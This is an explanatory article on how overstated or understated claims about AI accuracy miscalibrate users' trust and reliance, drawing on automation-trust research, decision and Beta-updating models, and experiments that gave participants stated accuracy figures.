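# How Overstated and Understated AI Capability Claims Distort Trust, and How Early Claims Can Be Corrected

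## What miscalibrated trust is, and how a capability claim can cause it

People usually hear what an AI system can do before they use it. A company publishes an accuracy figure, a newspaper compares a chatbot with a doctor, a carmaker picks a product name such as Tesla's Autopilot, or a colleague says the system is useless. Each of these is a capability claim, meaning a statement, figure, name or comparison about what a system can do or how well it does it. Trust is miscalibrated when it does not match what the system can do on the task at hand, and a claim that overstates or understates the system's abilities is one possible cause. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories that predates language models by decades.

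Suppose a legal research tool answers questions about case law, with citations, and gets 80 of every 100 answers right. The other 20 contain something false, such as a case that no court ever decided. These numbers are hypothetical but plausible. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's rules on AI in court filings, cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. One law firm buys the tool from a salesman who calls it as dependable as a senior associate. Another firm gets the same tool with a memo calling it an experimental chatbot that makes things up. A lawyer at the first firm is likely to paste the answers into a brief and file it with the false citations. A lawyer at the second will probably leave it unused and spend the afternoon doing research by hand that the tool would have got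 right four times in five.

### Trust, reliance and the two mistakes

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines. Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output or handing it the task. Lee and See took this distinction from a psychological framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior only if circumstances allow.

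So people's reliance on a tool doesn't always match their trust in it. A lawyer with a filing due in an hour may use a tool they distrust, and a lawyer who trusts it may skip it because setting it up takes too long. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, say that people also rely on language models to save time or reduce their workload, regardless of trust. A claim could therefore raise trust without changing behavior.

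Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two mistakes their traditional names, misuse for overreliance on automation and disuse for its neglect or underutilization. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. From here on, overreliance means acting on output that is wrong, or leaving output unchecked when checking would be worth the effort. Underuse means rejecting correct output, or not using a system that would improve the result. Redoing a pocket calculator's sums by hand is not worth the effort, for example, and how much checking is sensible depends on how serious each mistake would be.

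People can trust automation too much or too little without having heard a bad claim about it. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which often happen because designers ignored how rare the real danger is. Lee and See report that operators whose only job was to watch the automation noticed almost all of its failures, while operators who also had other tasks missed more. Anyone attributing miscalibrated trust to a claim therefore has to rule out false alarms and competing tasks first.

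Trust can fail to match a system in more ways than being too high or too low. Lee and See use three measures:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust; trust below it is distrust.
- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the tool slips from 95 percent accuracy to 60 and the lawyer's confidence barely moves, resolution is poor.
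- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function and the right moment. A lawyer whose trust is specific might let the tool summarize a statute, look up every citation it gives, and become warier in the week after a software update.

A true claim can still mislead. If a tool is 80 percent accurate across all questions but gets half of the questions about appeals wrong, the average will mislead a lawyer who asks only about appeals. Williams connects this to professional duty. The American Bar Association expects lawyers to decide how much to verify output based on the tool and the specific task. That requires evidence for each task, which Williams argues does not exist for legal AI.

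### Scoring reliance

Scoring how people rely on a given tool for a given task requires two rates, which Williams describes as how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The table gives invented results for four lawyers who each receive the same 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| What the lawyer heard, and did | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers caught (of 20) | Answers accepted in all (of 100) |
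|---|---|---|---|
| "As dependable as a senior associate"; accepts nearly everything | 80 (100%) | 2 (10%) | 98 |
| "Makes things up"; rejects nearly everything | 20 (25%) | 19 (95%) | 21 |
| "80 percent accurate"; accepts four answers in five at random | 64 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 80 |
| "80 percent accurate"; looks up the doubtful citations | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 80 |

Accepting everything or rejecting everything will maximize one of the two rates, so a score needs both. In the bottom two rows, both lawyers accept 80 answers in 100, which matches the tool's accuracy, so their reliance looks perfectly calibrated on average. Yet one of them acts on 16 false answers and the other on 4. An accurate claim about the tool can correct how many answers a lawyer accepts overall, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

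Some errors also remain hidden however carefully someone reads the output. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the tool missed. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation by looking it up, but finding a missing case means doing the research again, because nothing in the output points to it. A high catch rate for fabricated citations is therefore little evidence that lawyers also catch missed cases.

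Many studies record only the right-hand column of the table: how often people go along with the system. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, complain that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things and then measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported the share of cases in which users agreed with the AI, and eight that reported how often users switched to its answer. Neither number shows whether the advice was right. (These were the better studies, too. Raees and Papangelis had already thrown out several that measured nothing else.)

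The same ambiguity occurs outside the laboratory. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes officers who approve a stream of machine recommendations. Their approval rates rise both when the system improves and when approving becomes a habit. The paper's remedy is to record rejections and the reasons for them.

The two rates don't measure how often the tool changed the lawyer's mind, because a lawyer who accepts a correct answer may have known it already. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then look only at the cases where person and system differed. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance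 is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. Suppose the careful lawyer in the bottom row would have got 70 of the tool's 80 correct answers unaided. That leaves ten cases in which the tool could help, and the lawyer took its advice in six. The lawyer's relative AI reliance is therefore 60 percent, compared with an acceptance rate of 95 percent.

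These experiments could understate overreliance in ordinary use, because making people commit to an answer first also makes them think first, which a hurried user may not do.

A more ordinary difficulty with a very accurate system is that there are few errors to catch. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a lawyer would have to read about 2,000 answers to come across 20 errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors among otherwise verified cases, much as reactor operators face simulated emergencies when they requalify.

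All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly recommends the left one as shorter, but that path has no trees, and the hiker gets caught in a storm, slips and suffers a head injury. There is no good answer to whether the hiker's reliance was appropriate, because the tool compared the paths only by distance when the hiker needed shelter. Personal and moral advice is even harder to judge. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that such questions may have no single correct answer, and that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. When no output counts as correct, neither rate is meaningful, and it is hard to say what would count as overselling the system.

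### From a claim to a mistake

The case against bad claims runs through four steps, and it can break at any of them.

To distort trust, a claim first has to set an expectation, and older research on automation suggests that it can. Lee and See describe an experiment in which a written description of a machine's purpose gave operators high initial trust in it when they had little or no record of its performance. In another, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. The clean test is to give randomly chosen groups different claims about the same system and ask everyone, before first use, how many of the next 100 outputs they expect to be right.

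In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) showed a short video about police facial recognition to 711 people and one about paying by face to 227, then gave them a trust questionnaire. The researchers treated the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but nobody can tell whether a given person's trust is too high without comparing their score with the system's measured capability.

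The expectation then has to change how people use the system in their first hours with it, and it may not. Lee and See found that reliance depended on self-confidence as well as trust. Operators who were sure of their own skill and doubtful of the machine tended to keep manual control, while unsure operators relied on the automation. A glowing sales pitch might therefore influence a trainee much more than a lawyer with thirty years' experience. To test this step, researchers can compare the two rates between groups that heard different claims, using only the first few cases, before participants learn any outcomes.

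Early reliance in turn affects what evidence people see. A lawyer who never opens the tool doesn't see its 80 good answers, while one who pastes everything into a brief may not learn about the 20 bad ones until a judge finds them. Lee and See call this a closed loop. People don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it, and they monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails. The strength of this effect depends on the system. Skeptics can evaluate a tool's displayed suggestions without following them, but operators can't observe how an automatic pump controller performs until they switch it on. An experimenter can test the effect by showing some participants the outcome of every case and others only the outcomes of cases where they relied on the system. If the argument holds, participants who were given an understated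 claim should take longer to raise their expectations when they see only the cases where they relied on the system. Testing the effect of overstated claims requires a different comparison, in which some participants learn about errors only when they check for them.

The least certain part is whether the evidence then corrects the expectation. Lee and See report that trust falls after a fault and recovers gradually once someone repairs it. A fairly simple equation, in which a fault has its largest effect at once and a fading effect afterwards, accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. These findings suggest that people learn from the evidence. But first impressions last. People continued to place less trust in systems that started out unreliable and then improved. Lee and See also argue that a small difference in initial trust can lead one operator to use the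 automation and another to work by hand, after which their trust diverges further.

An inflated claim may also lead to underuse. People who expected a system to perform perfectly sometimes gave up on it when they found it imperfect.

Testing this last step requires following the same people through many cases, with feedback, to see whether groups that heard different claims converge and how many mistakes they make along the way. Few studies do this. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly measure single interactions, and that they measure overreliance more often than underuse (13 studies versus 8). Accident investigations cover cases with real stakes, which experiments lack. Investigators can establish that someone relied on a system too much, but seldom what that person would have done after hearing a more modest claim.

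### Claims that users can check, refuse or see corrected

If claims do harm in this way, some kinds of claim ought to do less of it than others.

A verifiable claim is one that users can test against cases whose outcomes they can learn. "Finds the controlling case in nine out of ten New York tenancy questions" is verifiable because a firm can give the tool fifty questions from closed matters and count how often it finds the right case. With fifty questions, the firm could detect a tool that succeeds only 60 percent of the time, but it could not reliably distinguish 90 percent from 85. "As dependable as a senior associate" is not verifiable unless someone specifies which associate and what task. Williams notes that users are expected to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" under New York's model court rule, while the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies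 and benchmarks are not available. Even a verifiable claim protects people only if someone tests it, and a lawyer who believes the sales pitch has the least reason to do so.

A claim is rejectable if users can easily decline to act on it by overriding or bypassing the system. For example, if the tool shows its suggested citation in a side panel, a lawyer who doubts it can ignore it and search the ordinary database. But if the firm canceled its database subscription because of the sales pitch, the lawyer has to act on the claim even if they doubt it.

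A claim is revisable if someone changes it when evidence contradicts it and tells users about the change. Suppose the vendor advertises 90 percent accuracy, then learns from customers' error reports that the tool gets only 70 percent of appeals questions right. The vendor would replace the figure and show a notice to everyone who opens the tool. Editing the website alone would not be enough, because a lawyer who had already read the old figure would still expect 90 percent.

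## Models of how a claim changes reliance, and when use corrects it

An accuracy claim can affect whether people use a system at all and whether they check what it produces. Fairly simple models of these two decisions can be used to estimate how much harm a false claim does and how many cases a person has to see before they stop believing it. These estimates depend heavily on what each model leaves out.

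### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI research tool to write internal memos. Looking up one of its answers takes 2 minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. An error that the lawyer misses takes 50 minutes to put right later. If the tool is right with probability p, unchecked answers cost (1 − p) × 50 minutes each on average, compared with 2 minutes for checking. More generally, if checking costs c and an uncaught error costs L, leaving output unchecked pays only when

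(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

Here the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. The lawyer doesn't know p, so they have to compare the threshold with the accuracy they believe the tool has. The table assumes that this belief comes straight from the vendor.

| Claimed accuracy | True accuracy | What the lawyer does | Cost per answer | Cost of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
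| 0.98 | 0.90 | Leaves answers unchecked | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Checks every answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | Checks every answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | Leaves answers unchecked | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The third row has by far the largest exaggeration, but it does no harm because even the inflated figure is too low for the lawyer to stop checking. In the last row, an exaggeration of two percentage points causes a loss because it raises the lawyer's belief above the threshold.

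In this model, a lawyer can lose at most 2 minutes per answer to an understated claim, the time an unnecessary check takes, but up to 48 to an overstated one. The loss from an understated claim stays that small only because the lawyer who distrusts the tool keeps using it. If they give up on it and spend half an hour on each question by hand, they could easily lose more time to the understated claim than to the overstated one.

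Real checks also miss errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search that is more likely to find an error the longer it lasts, with diminishing returns. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the worker misses it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate.

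If a system makes an error in 10 percent of drafts, a worker who knows this should check each draft for about 12 minutes, according to Lijo's formula. A worker who believes the error rate is 1 percent will spend less than a minute and will miss errors in 8.5 drafts out of 100 instead of 0.85. This worker seems about 12 minutes faster per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. A worker who believes the rate is 10 percent when it is 1 percent loses 7 minutes.

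These figures assume that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that workers decide in advance how long to look. Lijo also tried other assumptions about how quickly people find errors. The exact formulas did not hold under those assumptions, but in 12 comparisons overtrust never slowed the work or reduced its errors, and in 11 of them it made the work both faster and worse.

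Lijo then tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. It tended to check either everything or nothing, which fits the simple threshold better than a gradual reduction. The reviewer was a language model with the costs written into its prompt, so this is weak evidence about people.

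### When someone else pays for the mistake

The threshold should count all the time lost to an error, but people may count only the time they lose themselves. If a colleague loses 40 of the 50 minutes, the lawyer's own L is 10 and their threshold drops to 0.80. The lawyer will then leave a 90 percent accurate tool unchecked, even if they know its exact accuracy.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker chooses the probability of handing a task to the AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. If they detect an error, they redo the task themselves. Workers differ in how well they detect errors and how easily they can do the task by hand. The employer typically has more at stake in the outcome than the worker does.

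The worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it and accept the result unchecked, or delegate it and verify the result. Mixing these options doesn't help, because each extra bit of delegation is worth the same to the worker as the last. If delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better still. A tiny change in belief can therefore move a worker from doing the whole task by hand to delegating all of it. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster as people delegate more, some workers delegate only part of the task, but the overall pattern remains.

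In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. If workers overestimate the AI's accuracy at 70 percent, more of them delegate to it, and AI makes more of them less valuable to the employer. If they underestimate it at 60 percent, more of them do the work themselves, which prevents some of the harm from AI and some of the benefit.

In the example, a worker who can't spot any of the AI's errors gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. Because the AI is ten percentage points less reliable than the worker, delegating lowers the worker's average payoff by 1.4, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of doing the task by hand exceeds 1.4. Believing the 70 percent figure lowers this cutoff to 0.7, and believing the 60 percent figure raises it to 2.1.

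Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 1. With accurate information, the worker does it by hand. After hearing the inflated figure, the worker delegates it, which reduces the worker's payoff from 3.5 to 3.1 and the employer's from 7.2 to 4.9. A different worker, for whom the task costs 2, would delegate it with accurate information but does it by hand after hearing the understated figure. That worker's payoff falls from 3.1 to 2.5, while the employer's rises from 4.9 to 6.9. An understated claim can therefore protect an employer from a choice that a well-informed worker would make.

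Correcting claims about an AI's accuracy may not fix overreliance. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers can delegate more to the AI than is good for the employer even when they know exactly how accurate it is. Rewarding workers for checking the AI's output helps, if the employer can observe the checking.

Huang and colleagues used one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases to show how real data could supply the model's parameters. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 percent. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. These results fit the pattern of faster but worse work, but they come from only one clinician, and the researchers present them as an illustration rather than a test.

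### How much experience it takes to outweigh a claim

The model of delegation covers one task at a time, so the worker's belief never changes. A simple way to add learning is to treat a claim as if it were experience. A worker who hears "95 percent accurate" behaves as though they had already watched the system handle some number of cases and get 95 percent of them right. The number of imagined cases is the weight they give the claim. They add each new result to those cases, and their belief is the share of correct results in the combined total.

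Statisticians call this updating a Beta prior. Before using a system, a person usually has a range of possible accuracies in mind, some more plausible than others. A Beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each accuracy between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey, interprets them as the numbers of successful and unsuccessful interactions that a person expects beforehand. After s successes and f failures, the new curve is a Beta distribution with α + s and β + f in their place, and its average is

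(α + s) / (α + β + s + f).

Suppose an operator gives a claim of 95 percent accuracy the weight of 20 past cases, so α = 19 and β = 1. The system then gets 14 of its first 20 real cases right, and the operator now estimates its accuracy at (19 + 14)/40 = 0.825. A second operator gives the same claim the weight of 200 cases, sees the same results, and estimates (190 + 14)/220 = 0.927. If both operators are right 85 percent of the time on their own, and use the system only when they estimate that it is more accurate than they are, only the second will keep using it.

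If the system keeps getting 70 percent of cases right, the second operator's estimate of its accuracy will fall below 85 percent after about 134 cases, compared with 14 for the first operator. Over those 134 cases, the system makes about 40 errors, while the operator would have made about 20.

A weight of 200 might be reasonable if someone had tested the system on 200 cases like the operator's, but it is hard to justify for a slogan. The simple Beta model also holds that weight fixed, even when results cast doubt on the claim. A system that really was 95 percent accurate would make six or more errors in only about one of every 3,000 sets of 20 cases. A sensible operator who saw that many errors would start to wonder whether the vendor had tested the system on easier cases, or at all, and would give the claim less weight.

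It also assumes a single accuracy for every case. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an uneven system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but 80 percent of the walk across is on the long span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 meters. A benchmark that counts every area of knowledge equally can overstate a system's accuracy in the same way if the system is weak in the large areas, where people's questions tend to fall.

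People may also count a failure more heavily than a success. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) allow for this by giving the two separate weights. With unequal weights, even unlimited experience can leave someone with the wrong belief. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, belief in a system that is right 90 percent of the time will settle at 75 percent (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.3). The operator who is right 85 percent of the time will then stop using the system, even though it is more accurate.

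But both models describe trust, and a trust score isn't quite an estimate of accuracy. The starting values in the 2024 model represent a person's experience with automation in general, so applying them to a vendor's claim about one product is an extrapolation. Some evidence suggests that starting points last. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people's prior propensity to trust automation still predicted their trust after 40 cases, as did the system's actual reliability. However, propensity wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between people might explain the result.

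### Why the evidence may never arrive

Both operators in the example learned the outcome of all 20 cases, but people often see much less. Suppose a system is 95 percent accurate, but the operator who is right 85 percent of the time hears that it is only 60 percent accurate and gives that claim a weight of 20. They would change their mind after about 50 cases if they could watch the system work, but never if they did everything by hand and didn't see its output.

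Understated claims tend to last when they stop people from using a system, and overstated claims when they stop people from checking it, as in the closed loop that Lee and See describe. An understated claim that only makes people check more is less of a problem, because the lawyer who believes that the tool is 90 percent accurate checks every answer and soon has evidence that it is better than that.

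Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves a general result that covers both situations. Suppose people try something twice, and its payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Those who do well take ten more tries, and those who do badly take only one more. The mean of their final averages is −0.14 rather than zero, and about 59 percent of people end up with a negative average. This happens because ten new results dilute a lucky start, but only one dilutes an unlucky start. Denrell calls this negative bias the hot stove effect. If people instead gather more evidence when their first impression is bad, as the wary lawyer does by checking more, they tend to overestimate. The bias disappears in the long run if people keep sampling, but this doesn't help someone who has stopped entirely.

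A partial remedy is to keep checking a sample of cases. Under Lijo's rule, to be 95 percent confident that a system's error rate is below a given maximum, a user needs to check about 3 divided by that maximum cases and find no errors. The lawyer with a threshold of 0.96 accepts a maximum error rate of 4 percent and so needs 74 error-free cases. Even a tool that was right 98 percent of the time would pass this test less than a quarter of the time.

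Updates make a system's reliability harder to learn, because they change it. In Gans's model, reliability varies from task to task, and people learn about a task only by using the system for it or for something similar. They delegate only the tasks they are confident it can do. If an update improves the system at tasks very different from those, they see no evidence of the improvement and continue to avoid them, which Gans calls the abstention trap. A warning that was accurate about last year's version can become an understatement after such an update, which is one reason for vendors to withdraw old claims. Gans assumes that updates never make a system worse at anything. If they sometimes do, avoiding unfamiliar tasks is more sensible than it looks in the model.

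Using a system doesn't guarantee useful feedback either. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that AI explanations improved joint performance mainly when people also learned the outcomes and could work out when the AI was reliable. Judging reliability is harder when outcomes are late or noisy, or when nothing visible in a case predicts an error. A lawyer who hears about a false citation months later may not remember which tool it came from.

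In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), using AI on simple tasks led participants to overestimate its time savings even more than before and made them more likely to use it again. This may be because they saw how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. The finding is about speed and may not apply to judgments of accuracy.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, define calibration debt as "a growing mismatch between actual reliance and independently warranted reliance." The debt grows when fluent, fast and convenient output replaces verification. This can happen without anyone exaggerating, because people rely on the system more after a run of good results, and severe failures are too rare to correct them.

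Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose one answer in 500 contains a serious error that wastes 2,000 minutes, and checking an answer still takes 2 minutes. Unchecked errors then waste an average of 4 minutes per answer, so checking is worthwhile. Yet 82 percent of people who use the tool 100 times will encounter no such error, so from their own records they will have reason to think checking is a waste of time. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a conceptual account with a schematic graph and no measurements. To measure calibration debt, someone would first have to establish how much reliance was warranted, presumably by auditing cases that users had left unchecked.

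### When expectations change what people see

The Beta model also assumes that people record results correctly, whatever they heard beforehand. Two psychological theories predict that earlier claims do affect how people judge results, but in opposite directions. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to match what they expected, so a very positive claim makes the same performance look better. According to contrast theory, people judge by the gap between expectation and experience, so such a claim makes ordinary performance disappointing. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested these predictions by describing a chatbot in different ways. They found contrast for descriptions of its competence and assimilation for descriptions of its warmth.

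Either effect could reverse the decision in the Beta example. The first operator gave the 95 percent claim a weight of 20 and then saw 14 correct results in 20. If assimilation leads them to overlook or excuse two of the six errors, they count 16 correct results and their belief is 0.875, so they keep the system. If contrast leads them to count every error twice, their belief falls to about 0.72. That is lower than the 0.75 an operator would reach after hearing a modest claim of 80 percent, giving it the same weight and counting each error once. The simple Beta model can't produce this result, because with equal weights and equal evidence a higher claim always leaves a higher belief.

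Expectation confirmation theory, which the marketing scholar Richard Oliver developed around 1980, combines the two effects. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) describes how it applies to chatbots. People form expectations, perceive the chatbot's performance partly in light of them, and are satisfied or dissatisfied depending on how the two compare. Information systems researchers use much the same sequence to explain satisfaction with technology, under the name expectation disconfirmation theory (*Examining two Expectation Disconfirmation Theory Models*, 2012). A high expectation can improve perceived performance and also raise the standard people hold it to. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether a stronger claim will make users more or less satisfied unless someone has measured both effects.

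Whether an overstated claim raises or lowers people's opinion of a tool might depend on how far the claim exceeds the tool's performance. In assimilation-contrast theory, people absorb small differences between expectation and experience but react against large ones. For a tool that is 80 percent accurate, a claim of 85 percent might then improve people's opinion of it and a claim of 98 percent might damage it. Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, found that people could rate a product less favorably when it fell very far short of high expectations than when the gap was somewhat smaller. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014), in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research*, compared six models using data from 1,113 people at two points in time, and the assimilation-contrast model best explained their satisfaction, their use of the technology and their intention to use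 it. The theory is hard to apply to a new product because it can't be used to predict how large a gap has to be before people react against it.

Sometimes people see no clear gap between what they expected and what they got. In the two experiments of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants read about an adaptive AI system that actually did nothing. Their raised expectations of performance fell somewhat after they used it but didn't disappear. That looks like assimilation, but it could also be because participants couldn't tell how well they would have done without the supposed help.

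These theories mostly concern satisfaction and continued use, which can be high even when reliance is poor. For example, a lawyer who never checks an AI tool's citations may be very satisfied with the tool because its errors go unnoticed.

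## Experiments that give users accuracy figures, examples or limits before use

In the Beta model, the damage from a false claim depends on how much weight people give the claim, measured in past cases. The model doesn't provide that number, but researchers can estimate it by giving randomly chosen groups different information about the same system and comparing what they do next. These experiments mostly find that accuracy figures change people's trust, but that as few as 20 cases of experience can affect it more. They provide much less clear evidence on whether the change in trust made anyone's decisions worse.

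### An accuracy figure before and after feedback

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked 1,994 US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to make predictions about 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read both people's ages, what one of them valued in a partner, and how that person had rated the other. Participants predicted whether that person wanted a second date, saw a machine learning model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

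The researchers varied the accuracy they told participants to expect from the model. A fifth of the participants got no figure. The others read that the model had predicted correctly for 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of a large set of speed daters, and saw a reminder of this figure with every prediction. The researchers could state each figure truthfully because they had built four models that reached those accuracies on test data but made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the stated figure alone.

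Participants did not learn any outcomes during the first 20 dates. A feedback screen then showed them their own accuracy on those dates and the model's, which was always 80 percent. This 80 percent is the model's observed accuracy, the share of correct outputs that people see or learn about during use. Participants then made predictions for the other 20 dates.

Yin and colleagues measured how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, and how often people who initially disagreed with the model switched to its answer. At the end, participants rated how much they had trusted the model in each half, from 1 to 10. The table gives eta squared, the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounted for.

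| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-rated trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant but small, and one screen of feedback cut each of them by more than three quarters. Before feedback, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more than everyone else, while people who had read 60 or 70 percent behaved much like those who had no figure. Half the participants could earn 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50, but this made no detectable difference to how they responded to the claims.

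An observed accuracy of 80 percent is fairly close to most of these claims, so Yin and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the model was right either 55 or 100 percent of the time. They told each of the 757 participants that the model was either 60 or 90 percent accurate. Before feedback, the higher figure again made people follow the model more. This effect remained after people learned that the model had been right every time, but was not detectable after they learned that it had been right only 55 percent of the time.

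Dropping the claim at that point was sensible, because a model that really was 90 percent accurate would get 11 or fewer cases right in fewer than one of every 10,000 sets of 20. But in the last experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50 or 90 percent, and the higher figure still made a difference after people had seen the model get 55 percent of cases right. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because 50 and 90 are further apart than 60 and 90.

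In the main experiment, people followed the model more after feedback, even when they had read that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80 percent. If they had been comparing the model with the claim, they should have followed it less. They may have compared it with themselves instead, because the same screen showed them their own accuracy, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched the model's.

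Yin and colleagues looked at people whose own accuracy was above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy. These people tended to switch more after feedback, which suggests that they were comparing themselves with the model's actual record and not with the claim. The exception was when the stated accuracy was 90 percent and the observed accuracy was 55 percent. In that case, people who had done even worse than the model didn't follow it more. The gap between the claim and the result may have reduced their trust in the model, as contrast theory predicts, although this was an exploratory analysis.

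None of this shows that the inflated claims did harm. Suppose a participant is right 60 percent of the time, the model is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right about 73 percent of the time, so the participant should always switch to its answer. On average, no group in the main experiment switched in more than about 60 percent of disagreements. People were underusing the model, and the exaggerated accuracy figure of 95 percent led them to switch more often.

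People can also underuse a system after hearing a figure that is roughly right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. They answered 37 percent of the questions correctly alone and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI did as well as usual on these questions, copying its answers would have added another 26 percentage points. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't help (48.8 percent). The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

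### How much a claim counts next to experience

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 crowdworkers and varied three things at once. The model's stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent, and its observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55 or 95 percent. Each prediction also came with a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was right, and these scores were either all below 0.8 or all above it. Participants followed the same steps as before, but they also estimated how likely each prediction was to be correct.

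Accuracy claims changed people's belief in the model's predictions surprisingly little. Among people whose model was right 55 percent of the time, reading that it was 90 percent accurate instead of 60 percent raised average belief in a prediction by 2.7 percentage points before feedback. It raised switching by 5.5 points.

After feedback, everyone saw the same 20 predictions, so the researchers could compare all three kinds of information directly. The table uses Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

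| Measure after feedback | Stated accuracy, 90% against 60% | Observed accuracy, 95% against 55% | Confidence, high against low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are correct | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 | No clear effect |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | No clear effect |
| Self-rated trust | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.77 | No clear effect |

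The gap in observed accuracy was 40 points and the gap in stated accuracy was 30, but that can't explain a fourfold difference in switching. If trust rises in proportion to believed accuracy, applying the Beta model to these ratios suggests that people gave the stated accuracy as much weight as about 7 past cases when deciding whether to switch, and about 16 when judging whether a prediction was correct.

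Those are low weights for a figure that supposedly came from a large data set. They might be reasonable if participants suspected that the test data differed from the dates in front of them. But a small sample can mislead people about a good system. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, about 9 percent of its users will see it get 13 or fewer of their first 20 cases right. Rechkemmer and Yin also worry about this and suggest helping people see how uncertain such a small sample is.

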